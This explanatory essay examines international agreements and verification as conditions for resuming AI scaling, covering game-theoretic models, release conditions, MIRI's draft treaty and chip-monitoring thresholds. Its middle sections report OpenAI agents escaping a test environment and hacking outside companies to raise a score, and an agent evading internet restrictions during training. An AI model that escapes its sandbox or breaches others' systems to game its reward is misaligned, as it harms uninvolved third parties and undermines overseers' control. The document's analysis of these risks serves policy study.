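# International agreements and verification as conditions for resuming AI scaling

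## Why resumption might have to wait for an agreement

Scaling means making AI systems more capable by training them with more computation. During training, a developer runs a model through vast amounts of data and adjusts its internal settings until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. More broadly, scaling includes anything that advances the frontier (the most capable current systems), such as better algorithms.

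A hold is a period in which developers keep frontier capability at or below an agreed level. People can keep using existing systems, and safety research continues. Under some proposals, scaling resumes only once an agreement binds the states that matter and each party can check that the others comply without having to trust them, which is called verification. As of December 2026, no international hold is in force, so such a regime has only been proposed.

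The usual argument for pausing at a chosen level of capability, rather than stopping earlier or carrying on, is that AI can help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to speed up safety work radically but still too weak, given the precautions around them, to take power from humanity. Pausing below that level would leave most of the research to people working at human speed, while pausing above it would mean studying systems that could already take power. Carlsmith is unsure that the sweet spot will exist, or last long if it does. Systems in it would also be good at AI research in general, so anyone who broke the pause could advance AI quickly. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that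 regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, are more pessimistic. On Carlsmith's reading, they think AI labour will not be safe and useful for alignment research until enhanced human researchers have made a breakthrough in the field.

Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes a related argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any real extent, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. Today's models can do both, and Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

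A release condition is whatever must be true before states relax or end the hold. A technical release condition requires the developer of the next system to show, in a safety case (a structured argument from evidence), that training and running it is acceptably safe. An international release condition requires an agreement that binds the other states with the means to scale, and a way to verify that they comply. Either condition can be met without the other. A laboratory might have an excellent safety case while its rivals abroad remain free to scale, or a verifiable treaty might bind every state before anyone knows how to make the next model safe. The case for a technical condition is close to self-evident. The international condition needs more argument, because under it a developer that can already show its system is safe would still have to wait.

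### How the calls to pause changed

The international condition dates from the start of the modern debate about pausing AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that this request did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on one quickly, but no such pause followed.

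By 2025 campaigners had replaced the fixed term with open-ended conditions. The Statement on Superintelligence, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on AI far beyond human ability until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. In November 2025 MIRI published Scher and colleagues' full draft treaty for a halt that might last decades.

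In June 2026, Anthropic supported a pause option, but only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treated this as an extremely complex arms control proposal. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the incident led OpenAI to pause its own training. About a week later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure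 not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace the frontier as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay or its direction within nine hours. Amodei says explicitly that he is not proposing a halt to training, and he places coordination with authoritarian governments last among his three steps, as the hardest. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) listed obstacles to even a slowdown, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump.

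Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the closest thing to a detailed account of a pause that ends in resumed scaling. As the economist Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a contributor to the project calls the joint regime with China the plan's linchpin. In the scenario, American analysts insist that if the United States slowed down alone, it would give China a dangerous advantage.

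### From one restart to a shared danger

Suppose that during a hold on AI scaling, one developer resumes because it is satisfied that its next system is safe. Rivals that were willing to hold as long as everyone else did would then resume too, to avoid falling behind, whether or not they had a safety case of their own. The argument for an international condition begins with this problem.

This reflex has modest experimental support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants for a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either safe development, worth one step, or unsafe development, worth one and a half steps and more money but with a growing chance of a setback at the end. The study predicted that players' choices would depend on the size of the risk and on their own taste for risk,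 but the data supported neither prediction. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. They were also more likely to choose it when they had fallen behind, but that effect was statistically significant only when the regression also included players' first-round choices. The players were not governments, and a setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the result bears on the impulse to match a rival and much less on how states would weigh a common catastrophe.

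Once the race is on, safety work competes with speed for the same resources. Gan points out that a laboratory's chips serve customers, train stronger models or support safety research, and that a chip busy with one of these is lost to the others. The full-speed race in Gan's model gives half of all computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* puts the pressure into a formula. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by a rivalry coefficient ψ greater than zero:

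security of *i* = capability of *i* − ψ × capability of *j*

If alignment work slows capability growth at all, a country that does more of it than it must becomes less secure, and in equilibrium every country cuts alignment work to the minimum it can accept. This result follows almost directly from the formula's omission of the harm a catastrophe would do. It describes governments that fear defeat and give little weight to disaster, as some governments may.

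The last step in the argument is that one developer's carelessness also harms others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a disaster that would end their profits. The July 2026 break-in is a small real example. OpenAI's agents entered the systems of companies that had no part in the test, though the damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

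Purely technical release conditions leave a gap, because a safety case for one system does not cover the systems that rivals build in response, which may be more dangerous. This is a good reason to want an agreement. Whether it is also a reason to delay resumption until there is one depends on what rivals are doing in the meantime and what each side stands to gain.

### Two states, four outcomes

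Gan models the choice as a game between two states, each of which either holds or advances. In each cell, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

| | B holds | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

In Gan's calculation, survival is worth 1 to each state and strategic control is worth a further 4, which the two share equally if both hold or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing reduces a state's payoff by 0.8, and holding reduces it by 0.2. If both hold, each state's expected payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A state that advances alone takes all the control, and its expected payoff is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan concedes that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, so the numbers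 only illustrate the structure of the incentives.

That structure is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios also used for the laboratories' position. Both states would rather hold together (2.5 each) than race (1.0 each). But A does better by advancing whether B holds (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). When neither can see what the other is doing, each advances, and both end up with 1.0.

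If A can detect B's breach early enough to restart its own programme, B's cheating leads to the race, worth 1.0, instead of an unanswered lead, worth 3.2. B then does better by keeping the agreement, which is worth 2.5. A promise alone doesn't change these payoffs, which is the central reason why proposals tie resumption to verification as well as to signatures.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith suggests that the prisoner's dilemma may make the situation look harder than it is. In one example, a country that builds superintelligence alone runs a 50 percent risk of human extinction. The risk is 60 percent if its competitor builds it first and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country facing those odds has good reason to rush if the other is rushing. But if the other holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to its own chance of extinction, and a more favourable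 world order may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each player wants to hold back if the other does, so the difficulty is assuring each that the other will.

Small changes turn Gan's table into Carlsmith's. If advancing alone carried a 35 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 20, its payoff would be 2.45, slightly less than if both states held, so the temptation to advance alone would be gone. If instead a state valued control at less than twice its own survival, where Gan assumes four times, holding would be its better choice whatever the rival did. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how dangerous governments believe their own projects to be, and on how much they want to be in charge afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar division with a different model. Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, both racing and restraint are possible when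 it is intermediate, and only restraint is stable when it is high. They wrote about firms, but think the results might apply to the United States and China.

Verification is still necessary. In a stag hunt, a state holds back only if it believes the other is holding back, and it needs grounds for that belief. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can then build a bigger lead before anyone reacts. Neither game describes a government that does not believe in the danger at all. Carlsmith notes that such a government may race whatever others do and see nothing to gain from an agreement.

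### Waiting for others, and holding together

The idea that resumption must wait for an agreement covers two quite different situations.

In a partial hold, some states have stopped and will resume only when others join, but they lose ground while they wait. Gan's table gives such a state a value of 0.6 for waiting and 1.0 for resuming, so its promise to wait until the rival signs is hard to believe unless it has a lead it can give up, and leads are short. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China together, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years. Gan uses a longer guess from the AI Futures Project, that a rival six months behind might need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped, because a follower that learns from the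 leader runs out of things to copy.

Amodei accepts the same limit. Berkowitz quotes his essay as warning that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. Anthropic had made the point more generally in June, saying that a slowdown that merely lets the least cautious catch up could leave everyone less safe (reproduced in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*). A state can still choose to keep holding back after its lead has gone. Carlsmith calls this dropping out of the race and sees some merit in it, since the state can go on supplying safety research to others, but the danger then comes from whoever is still racing.

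In a common hold, every state that matters has stopped scaling, so none is openly catching up. Whether controlled scaling can resume then depends on whether verification is good enough. Verification is harder after a restart than during the hold, because inspectors have to tell approved training runs from forbidden ones, whereas during the hold any large run is a breach.

Gan's simulations suggest that a joint pause helps mainly because it can last longer than a pause by one country. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. A twelve-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29 percent, and a twelve-month pause by both lowers it only slightly further, to 27 percent. A twenty-four-month pause by both lowers it to 7 percent. The absolute figures mean little, since the scenario assumes that unrestrained development by one country carries a 75 percent risk, but it matters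 a great deal whether the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its development. The 7 percent figure depends on this being true. If the slower country also carries on to the end, with its weaker safety research, the same twenty-four-month pause leaves the risk at 79 percent.

On that assumption, a pause that expires without further conditions resolves very little, and the terms under which each country later resumes scaling matter as much as the pause's length. Carlsmith reaches a compatible view without using the model. On this account, restraint should work more like a standing approval process, in which a developer has to meet standards again at each new level of capability, than like a single long pause followed by a return to the same race.

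## The rule that ends the hold, and who applies it

A rule for ending a hold has to settle which evidence counts, who judges it, and what happens if the judges cannot agree. OpenAI faced a small version of this problem, with itself as judge, after an agent in one of its training runs got past the company's internet restrictions on 20 September 2026 and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run, and IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that it then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It would resume once it had confirmed the repair and done more red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to defeat its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives 1 October as the end of the pause. The company had tightened its security and barred internet access during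 frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

This release condition was narrow and quick to check, because it required OpenAI to repair a known fault and then attack the repair. But OpenAI wrote the condition, gathered the evidence and ruled on it. Its standing rules work similarly. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework also commits OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches "Critical" risk, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that this commitment is voluntary.

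The September incident exposed a weakness in OpenAI's safety case, which had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It said it was still working towards full safety cases.

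A company repairing one fault may be able to judge for itself when to resume, but its judgement gives rivals no reason to pause or resume with it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. States that share a hold need a condition for ending it that a suspicious rival would accept. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI promises to argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

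### Dates, tests, panels and votes

The simplest condition is a fixed date, which requires no evidence and no decision unless the parties want an extension. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares ways out of an agreement that caps training compute. It rates a fixed date high for clarity but low for tracking risk, because the date arrives whether or not anyone has made AI safer. Developers who expect the cap to lapse can spend the last years preparing a burst of training for the day after, and anyone with a stake in renewal knows when to lobby.

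A measurable test ties the end of the hold to evidence. Whoever runs the test decides when the hold ends but has little discretion, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the test. Under one condition Finke describes, the hold would end once a system above some level of capability produces no harmful output when skilled people attack it. In one trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a system and none of them broke its defences on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days, so a hold that depended on the first result would have ended too early. Finke also considers mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements. This would be far harder to fool, but many developers treat provably safe AI as out of reach, so the condition might never be met.

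*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Ordinary evaluations are therefore also limited because they are best at clearing weak models, while the models awaiting clearance at the end of a hold will be strong. Other industries set numerical limits on risk. For new reactors, the American nuclear regulator aims for less than one chance in 10,000 per year of core damage. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

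Governments could instead count accidents and relax the cap after a quiet period. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Finke objects that somebody who wanted to prolong the hold could stage incidents, and that a good record with today's systems is weak evidence that more capable ones are safe.

An appointed body can weigh evidence that no single test captures, including safety cases. A council of experts might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Or it might rule on whether specific research problems have been solved, as with the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. But governments may be more or less cautious than the council, and may, for example, give unemployment more weight relative to loss of control over AI. Finke expects some governments to see the council's verdict as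 a limit on their sovereignty and to stay out of the agreement for that reason. Companies with money at stake would also work hard to satisfy the wording of the council's criteria, whether or not they had reduced the underlying danger.

A political vote leaves the decision with governments or their publics, who may take anything into account. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 combines this with expert judgement, since its ban would end only with both scientific agreement and public support. The full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, sets no threshold for either condition and does not specify who would apply them. The organisers' polling found 64 percent agreement with the statement and 5 percent support for the status quo, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence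 For Now*. Those figures measure support for the ban, and nobody has said what figure would count as support for ending it, or in which countries. In *The perpetual technological cage*, a signatory defends the demand for wide consent by arguing that without a global consensus everybody would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. That is a fair reason to seek consent outside the leading states, though it also increases the number of people who could block an end to the ban.

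*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues for the campaign group ControlAI, makes ending the hold depend on finishing earlier stages. States first pass measures strong enough to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then build international institutions that can survive geopolitical rivalry. After that, humanity works on the foundations of powerful AI under human control, including a science of measuring intelligence. The safeguards should be able to last 20 years, but the hold does not automatically expire then. This order makes sense because present tests are poor, but it delays a usable test for a long time.

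The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues reverses the usual order. Development continues by default, but models above a compute threshold undergo audits at intervals during training. A network of national AI safety institutes carries out the most sensitive audits, and if the institutes find the risk unacceptable, governments must ensure that development of the model stops. This avoids a general hold before anyone has shown a danger, and it needs no separate decision to resume. However, it relies heavily on auditors noticing the danger in time, with methods that the UK's institute says cannot certify a system as safe. For security reasons, an institute may also get deep access only to models built in its own country, so every other state would have to trust its verdict on a model in which that country has an interest.

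### How earlier treaties end

Finke looked for precedents in eight agreements on weapons and the environment, counting the ozone convention and its Montreal Protocol as one. None of them specifies a point at which the parties have achieved their purpose and the treaty ends. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave before that purpose is achieved.

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow came closest to a scheduled review. START, which cut the two sides' means of launching nuclear weapons, had a 15-year term that could be extended by five years. Either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Its successor, New START, had a ten-year term, which the two governments extended by five years with a month to spare. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired. The Anti-Ballistic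 Missile Treaty had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2002, citing the threat of missiles from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members still do not accept that it has left. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed any signatory to end the whole agreement after about 14 years by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so.

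The ozone agreements offer a more hopeful model. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments committed to research before they knew which limits they needed, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke adapts this for AI by setting the limits first and leaving the conditions for lifting them until later, because AI moves too fast for states to study the problem while development continues unrestrained.

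Finke compares the options on four properties. A condition is accurate if it tracks whether the risks have fallen, even when companies try to meet only its literal terms and others try to keep the limits in place. It is verifiable if everyone can tell when it has been met. It preserves sovereignty when a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes, and it has precedent if something similar has worked before.

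| Release condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
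| Conditions specified later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

Preparedness here covers both safety research and society's ability to absorb the effects of AI. The grades are one researcher's judgement and are slightly inconsistent, since the precedent for having no release condition is low in the paper's text but medium in its table. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments would put more weight on the other three properties.

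Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which the parties set up an organisation to propose release conditions. These conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic upheaval in society. If the parties cannot agree on the proposals by the end of the five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Any state may withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice.

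The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, has obtained enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of such a data centre so far took about four months. With a longer notice period, a signatory might still be bound when its new rival was ready to train. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty is weak support for this, since several parties violated its spirit or its terms before Japan ended it.

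The larger difficulty is that nobody has written the recommended condition yet, so the table's last row has no grade for its accuracy, the property that Finke ranks highest. Five years of restrictions would let the organisation see how safety research fares under them, which is a real advantage over drafting everything at the start. But the quality of the condition would then depend on what the parties can agree on in year five.

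### Does MIRI's agreement have a way out?

A similar question divides people who want international control of AI. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks strategies by the political will they need. Plan A, which needs the most, relies on strong international cooperation to spread the development of powerful AI over about ten years, with heavy investment in safety. The AI Futures Project's later scenario has the same name and central idea, and calls for several companies in several countries to scale "slowly and safely" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026).

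When MIRI announced its draft agreement, supporters of Plan A objected that it had no exit plan. Defenders replied that MIRI does intend humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and that the draft creates an international body that can change the rules and judge safety cases once developers produce credible ones. They argued that anything more specific would be false precision, because the people who face the decision will know far more than anyone drafting a treaty now.

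The critics answered that a body which approved new systems based on safety cases would in effect be running Plan A. They objected more to the draft's restrictions on AI research in the years before then, which they said would slow the alignment work that safety cases depend on. The critics would let researchers study the most capable systems that people can keep under control, and would accept a safety case based on control alone, meaning evidence that a system could not cause a catastrophe even if its goals were bad. The defenders thought exceptions could address the objection about research. A safety team that needed more computing power could apply for it, and the international body would grant the request after independent researchers had confirmed the need.

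The draft gives some account of how the halt would end, so the charge that it has no exit is too strong. Scher and colleagues present the halt as lasting until developers can build superintelligence safely, and Finke finds three more specific conditions in their work: an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence are effective, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution. It remains unclear how anybody would establish that these conditions had been met, and how long the research would take under the restrictions. The answer depends largely on whether Carlsmith's sweet spot exists, where AI systems can do the hard parts of alignment research while people can still control them. If it does, a regime that keeps such systems out of reach prolongs the halt. If the systems become too dangerous before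 they can do that research, Plan A's research programme accounts for a large part of the risk.

### When the parties deadlock

Leaving the decision for later makes the default very important. Suppose two states share a hold, and a council of experts puts the risk of catastrophe from a supervised restart at 5 percent. One state would accept a 10 percent risk, but the other would accept no more than 1 percent.

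Suppose first that the agreement lapses unless both states renew it. The bolder state can then end the limits by refusing to renew. The cautious state can foresee this and will probably sign a release condition it considers too weak, because a supervised restart at 5 percent is still better for it than an uncontrolled race.

If the hold instead continues until both states agree to lift it, the cautious state only has to refuse, and the bolder one must wait, offer more safeguards or withdraw. If further safeguards would bring the risk down to 1 percent, the bolder state has a strong reason to offer them. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the state that prefers the default can hold out for better terms.

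Read literally, Finke's proposal has the agreement end after five years unless the parties agree on either the release conditions or the two-year extension. Finke suggests that the treaty could name a subset of signatories whose consent is enough to move to the next phase. This would stop a minor party from blocking the new conditions, but any workable subset would presumably include the United States and China, and either could still withhold consent until the agreement expired.

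The Statement on Superintelligence has the opposite default, since its ban stays until both conditions are met. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is less clear about its default. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But they also write that states should pause development if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts it on the institutes. Because evaluations are immature, the most common situation may be that an institute has too little evidence to decide either way. It could then read the treaty as grounds to stop the model or to let it continue.

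In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a line of research stays permitted unless the parties agree to ban it. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, the parties would let each other see practically all AI research, discuss anything one of them disliked, and perhaps agree to ban it. Researchers can therefore carry on without prior approval, which suits a field where regulators cannot list every dangerous idea in advance. But a state that gains from a risky experiment has an incentive to prolong the discussion.

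The damage from a lapse depends on what the parties have built up during the hold. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises Plan A for pausing AI software progress from about 2030 while the world's computing power keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal broke down in 2040, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, would have roughly 10,000 times as much computing power available. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, defends this growth as long as the parties are cooperating, but accepts that they should prepare measures beforehand to make chips easier to control if cooperation fails. Without such measures, letting the hold lapse by default suits Plan A poorly, but it is much less dangerous under a hold that also limits the supply of chips.

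### Could the hold last for ever?

Critics of an agreement-based condition fear that it could freeze AI indefinitely, even after researchers had solved the safety problem. Several of the conditions above could allow this. A minority of worried experts can always deny that a consensus exists. If ending the hold requires a global AI project with a particular state as a member, that state can prolong the hold by staying out. A country that lags in AI may favor the hold whatever the evidence shows. Meanwhile, everyone goes without the medical and economic benefits of better systems.

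Some advocates accept a permanent hold, at least above a certain level of capability. Finke cites Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) as a case for never developing some kinds of AI, which would mean an agreement with no release condition. MIRI's supporters, however, say that never building superintelligence would itself be a catastrophe, so they have reason to want the hold to end.

Another reply is that a hold need not stop all progress. Under the compute cap that Finke assumes, developers would keep improving AI through better data and algorithms. Plan A allows far more. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes its scenario, in which the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, although superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. The reply is weaker for MIRI's draft, which would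 also restrict research on algorithms.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to any treaty can also end it by unanimous consent. In rare cases, a single state may withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change has radically transformed its obligations. Finke thinks the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories might count as such a change. Progress in safety research probably would not, because the parties would have foreseen it from the beginning.

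The record of earlier treaties gives more reason to fear that a halt will collapse than that it will become permanent. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when it no longer wanted the limits, Japan ended the naval treaty, and New START expired. Supporters of Plan A who have run war games of an international AI regime report that the regime often breaks down, and they worry about how much politics could change over a 30-year halt.

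Defenders of a long hold can still argue that governments can lift a hold that has lasted too long, but may be unable to undo a restart that came too early. This is a good argument for letting the hold continue when the parties deadlock, provided that they keep observing it. If the state more eager to resume scaling would leave the agreement rather than wait, the more cautious state may be safer with a weaker condition for resuming that both will keep.

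## What the agreement has to bind

During a hold, governments need to know exactly what they have agreed to stop, and companies need to know what they may still do. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 sets this out in detail. Scher and colleagues call its numbers best guesses that negotiators would revise, and they expect its provisions to be divided among several treaties, as happened with nuclear weapons.

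Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, which starts with only the United States and China, sets policy and the budget and acts only when all its members agree. It appoints the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the technical rules. Any council member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other states can join the agreement, but they get a council seat only if the council's members approve.

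### Training, chips and research

The draft's rules get stricter as the number of operations in a training run rises. The draft also limits how much computing capacity anyone can keep outside a declared facility, meaning a data centre that a state has reported to the regime and opened to its inspectors. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

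| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval on site, monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared facility |

Post-training is further training of a model after its main training. The draft also counts any new training of a model older than the agreement as post-training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot stop people from using those copies, but they can stop people from improving them substantially, because that takes a lot of chips.

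In the monitored band, a developer must submit its training code, estimate the total FLOP and give the technical body supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector must then both approve the run in writing at the site. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying behaviour. The technical body can also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

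The rules on chips mean that states don't have to trust each other to keep to the training limits. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must bring every cluster above the 16-chip threshold into declared facilities. Private owners keep their chips. Large data centres can stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters may have to move them into a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each state must then update its register of clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Scrapping broken chips also requires oversight, in case somebody repairs them.

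Untracked new chips would soon make the register useless, so inspectors follow each chip from fabrication to installation. The industry is unusually easy to watch. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce those processors. China's growing domestic industry is the main complication. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. The technical body would normally approve chip sales between members, but sales of chip-making equipment need the council's consent, because a factory could keep supplying a state for years after that state left the agreement. The council can also cap yearly production to prevent stockpiling.

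Finally, the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on methods for training it outside monitored sites. It also covers work on better chips and ways of making them, partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less power and is easier to hide. The technical body decides which of this work to ban outright and which to monitor. Nobody may fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal.

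### Why 16 chips

The limit on unmonitored clusters makes sense only together with the limits on training. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In real training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable figure. Sixteen chips then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

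10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years

The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the monitored band within three weeks, but would need five years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years, because they assume the chips use 8-bit numbers, which is faster, and run at half their maximum speed. Their shorter times are the safer basis for a rule, since a cheat would choose the fastest method. On the same assumptions, 100 hidden chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months.

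A lower line would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that authorities can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the line affects almost no hobbyists.

Large data centres can quickly exceed the training limit. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest known data centre at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, it could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than half an hour. Inspectors can learn almost nothing about compliance from such a site's location unless they also know what its chips are doing.

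### How a fixed limit loosens

Better algorithms and training data reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability, so a limit that stays at 10²⁴ FLOP permits more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the requirement falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would produce a model that would take 27 times as much computation today, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

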